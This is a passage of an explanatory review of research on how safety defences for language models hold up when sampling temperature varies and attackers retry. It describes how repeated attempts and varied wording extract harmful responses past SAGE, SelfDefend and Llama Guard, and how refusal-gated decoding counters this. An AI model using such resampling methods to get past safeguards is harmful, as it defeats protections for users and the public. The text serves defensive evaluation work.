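SAGE prompts the model to assess the request and then answer it in the same response, so each attempt samples a new assessment as well as a new answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, lowering the temperature to 0 cut the number of broken behaviours by 73% with SAGE, compared with 14% without a defence. SelfDefend puts a similar question to a separate model that always runs at temperature 0. With SelfDefend, the number fell by 38% on Llama-3.1-8B, and on the other three models it fell by about as much as it did without a defence.

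The undefended figures matter because temperature also changes the answers. Zhang and colleagues compare each defence's fall with the fall for the undefended model, which removes much of this effect but perhaps not all. The gap between SAGE and SelfDefend was clear on the three smaller models. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap was in the same direction but could be due to chance.

A test with one attempt would have missed this weakness. On Gemma, 99.8% of individual attempts against SAGE produced no harmful response, compared with 95.6% against Llama Guard. Yet over 100 attempts, the attack produced a harmful response at least once for 12 behaviours against SAGE and 10 against Llama Guard, too small a difference to rank them.

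A safety check that gives a fixed verdict for each prompt does not protect against an attacker who changes the prompt. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Guard failed on 13 behaviours when every attempt used the same prompt and on 57 when the wording varied. SAGE failed on 67 and 74, respectively. Zhang and colleagues recommend running the safety check in a separate, deterministic call, but they did not measure how often such a check would refuse harmless requests.

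The counts also include responses that vary widely in severity. In an earlier round of tests on Llama-3.1-8B with SAGE, 67 behaviours counted as broken under the usual standard, but only 24 did under a stricter one that required usable detail.

Soft best-of-N was not among the defences tested, but its final step is also random. The system may refuse on one attempt and comply on the next, even if the scorer gives each candidate the same rating every time. A developer could prevent this by storing the response to each prompt and returning it when someone repeats the exact prompt. However, the Llama Guard results suggest that an attacker could then get a new draw by changing the wording.

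### Token sampling temperature and refusals

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first published December 2025) measured how consistently models refuse at different token sampling temperatures. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each responded to 876 plainly worded harmful requests, five times at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

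The table gives the share of requests for which the label changed at least once across the five responses.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Across all temperatures, the models refused between 78.5% (Gemma) and 92.5% (Qwen 3) of the time. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because more responses were incoherent. The average result can therefore look slightly better while the outcome for each request becomes less predictable.

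About 13% of the combinations of model and request (454) produced full compliance at least once. Among these, the median expected number of attempts before compliance was two. Because this median excludes the other 87%, it doesn't mean that most harmful requests succeed on the second attempt. Copyright requests, which are less dangerous than many others, were by far the most unstable category.

Some of the changes came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but the judge still gave mixed labels on nine of those requests. The judge probably ran at a temperature of 1, the default for its interface. A scorer that samples its ratings could add the same kind of noise to response weights.

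Experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues help explain why an average can hide the effect of temperature. Across 100 harmful prompts, the average success rate for one attempt stayed mostly flat until the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. For example, suppose 10 of 100 prompts always succeed at a low temperature and the rest never do, while at a higher temperature 50 prompts succeed a fifth of the time. The average is 10% in both cases, but with ten attempts per prompt, 10 prompts would succeed at least once at the low temperature and about 45 would at the high one.

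Howard and colleagues studied higher temperatures, up to 2, in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. They gave seven open models 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmful, and drew ten responses to each prompt at every temperature. Their baseline was greedy decoding, meaning a token sampling temperature of zero. They measured how many of the prompts refused at baseline each model still refused when it sampled.

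For Llama-3.1-8B on JailbreakBench, this share fell from 99.7% at a temperature of 1 to 98.6% at 1.5 and 92.0% at 2. The average across models and datasets at a temperature of 2 was 91.9%. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts that it refused under greedy decoding had at least one coherent response among the ten that wasn't a refusal.

If every prompt had an 8.1% chance of losing its refusal in each response, 57% of prompts would lose it at least once in ten responses. The observed shares are lower, partly because the losses were concentrated on certain prompts and partly because the ten-response count leaves out incoherent text.

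### Refusal-gated decoding

As a remedy, Howard and colleagues propose using greedy decoding to decide whether to refuse. The model starts a greedy response, and after each token the system compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. If the text no longer matches any of them, the system discards it and samples a response at the chosen temperature. If it keeps matching, the model finishes the greedy refusal and the system returns it.

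A few tokens are usually enough because refusals are so uniform. Of Qwen2.5's 91 greedy refusals on the harmful JailbreakBench prompts, 87 began with the same four words, "I'm sorry, but I". For each model, the team added openings from that model's refusals to a general list.

At a temperature of 2, the method raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of prompts that lost their refusal in at least one of ten responses fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%, depending on the model. For prompts that the model didn't refuse, the median response time rose by 2.2% to 4.3%. Writing a full greedy response before sampling would have nearly doubled the response time, while a variant that predicts refusals from the model's internal activity added at most 0.5%.

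The method preserves needless refusals as well as correct ones, so its effect on helpfulness depends on the model's greedy decisions. A response counted as accurate if it refused a harmful prompt or answered a harmless one. For Llama at a temperature of 2, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 89.4% on JailbreakBench, from 89.7% to 90.9% on XSTest and from 82.4% to 83.8% on WildJailbreak. At a temperature of 1, it hardly changed.

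The greedy check should give the same result each time for the same prompt. But it offers no protection if an adversarial prompt makes the greedy response comply, and Howard and colleagues tested only plainly worded requests.

A developer using soft best-of-N could add the greedy response to the candidates, so that they include a refusal whenever the model refuses under greedy decoding. The scorer could still select a helpful answer when the refusal was needless. Neither Howard and colleagues nor Larsen reweighted responses, so this combination needs its own test.

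### Retuning the weight temperature

Changing the token sampling temperature changes the mix of candidates, so a weight temperature chosen at one setting may fail at another. Suppose a model refuses an adversarial prompt in 20% of its samples, and a developer calibrates a system that uses ten candidates and beta = 2, which refuses that prompt 82% of the time. An operator then raises the token sampling temperature to get more varied writing, and the model's refusal rate falls to 10%. With the same beta and scores, the system refuses 58% of the time. No weight temperature could raise this above 65%, because 35% of the sets of ten candidates would contain no refusal.

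The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts would rise from 86% to over 99%. A test with one attempt at the original setting would not have shown either figure.

The best weight temperature could also change in the other direction. A low token sampling temperature makes the candidates more alike, so if the model's most likely response to a harmless prompt is a refusal, there may be no helpful answer to choose. Different wording may also change the scores, so the old beta may no longer work even if the refusal rate stays the same.

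A developer should therefore draw new candidates and repeat the search at every token sampling temperature that users can select. If that takes too much computing, the developer can fix the token sampling temperature at the value used for calibration, or allow only a few tested values and store a separate beta for each.
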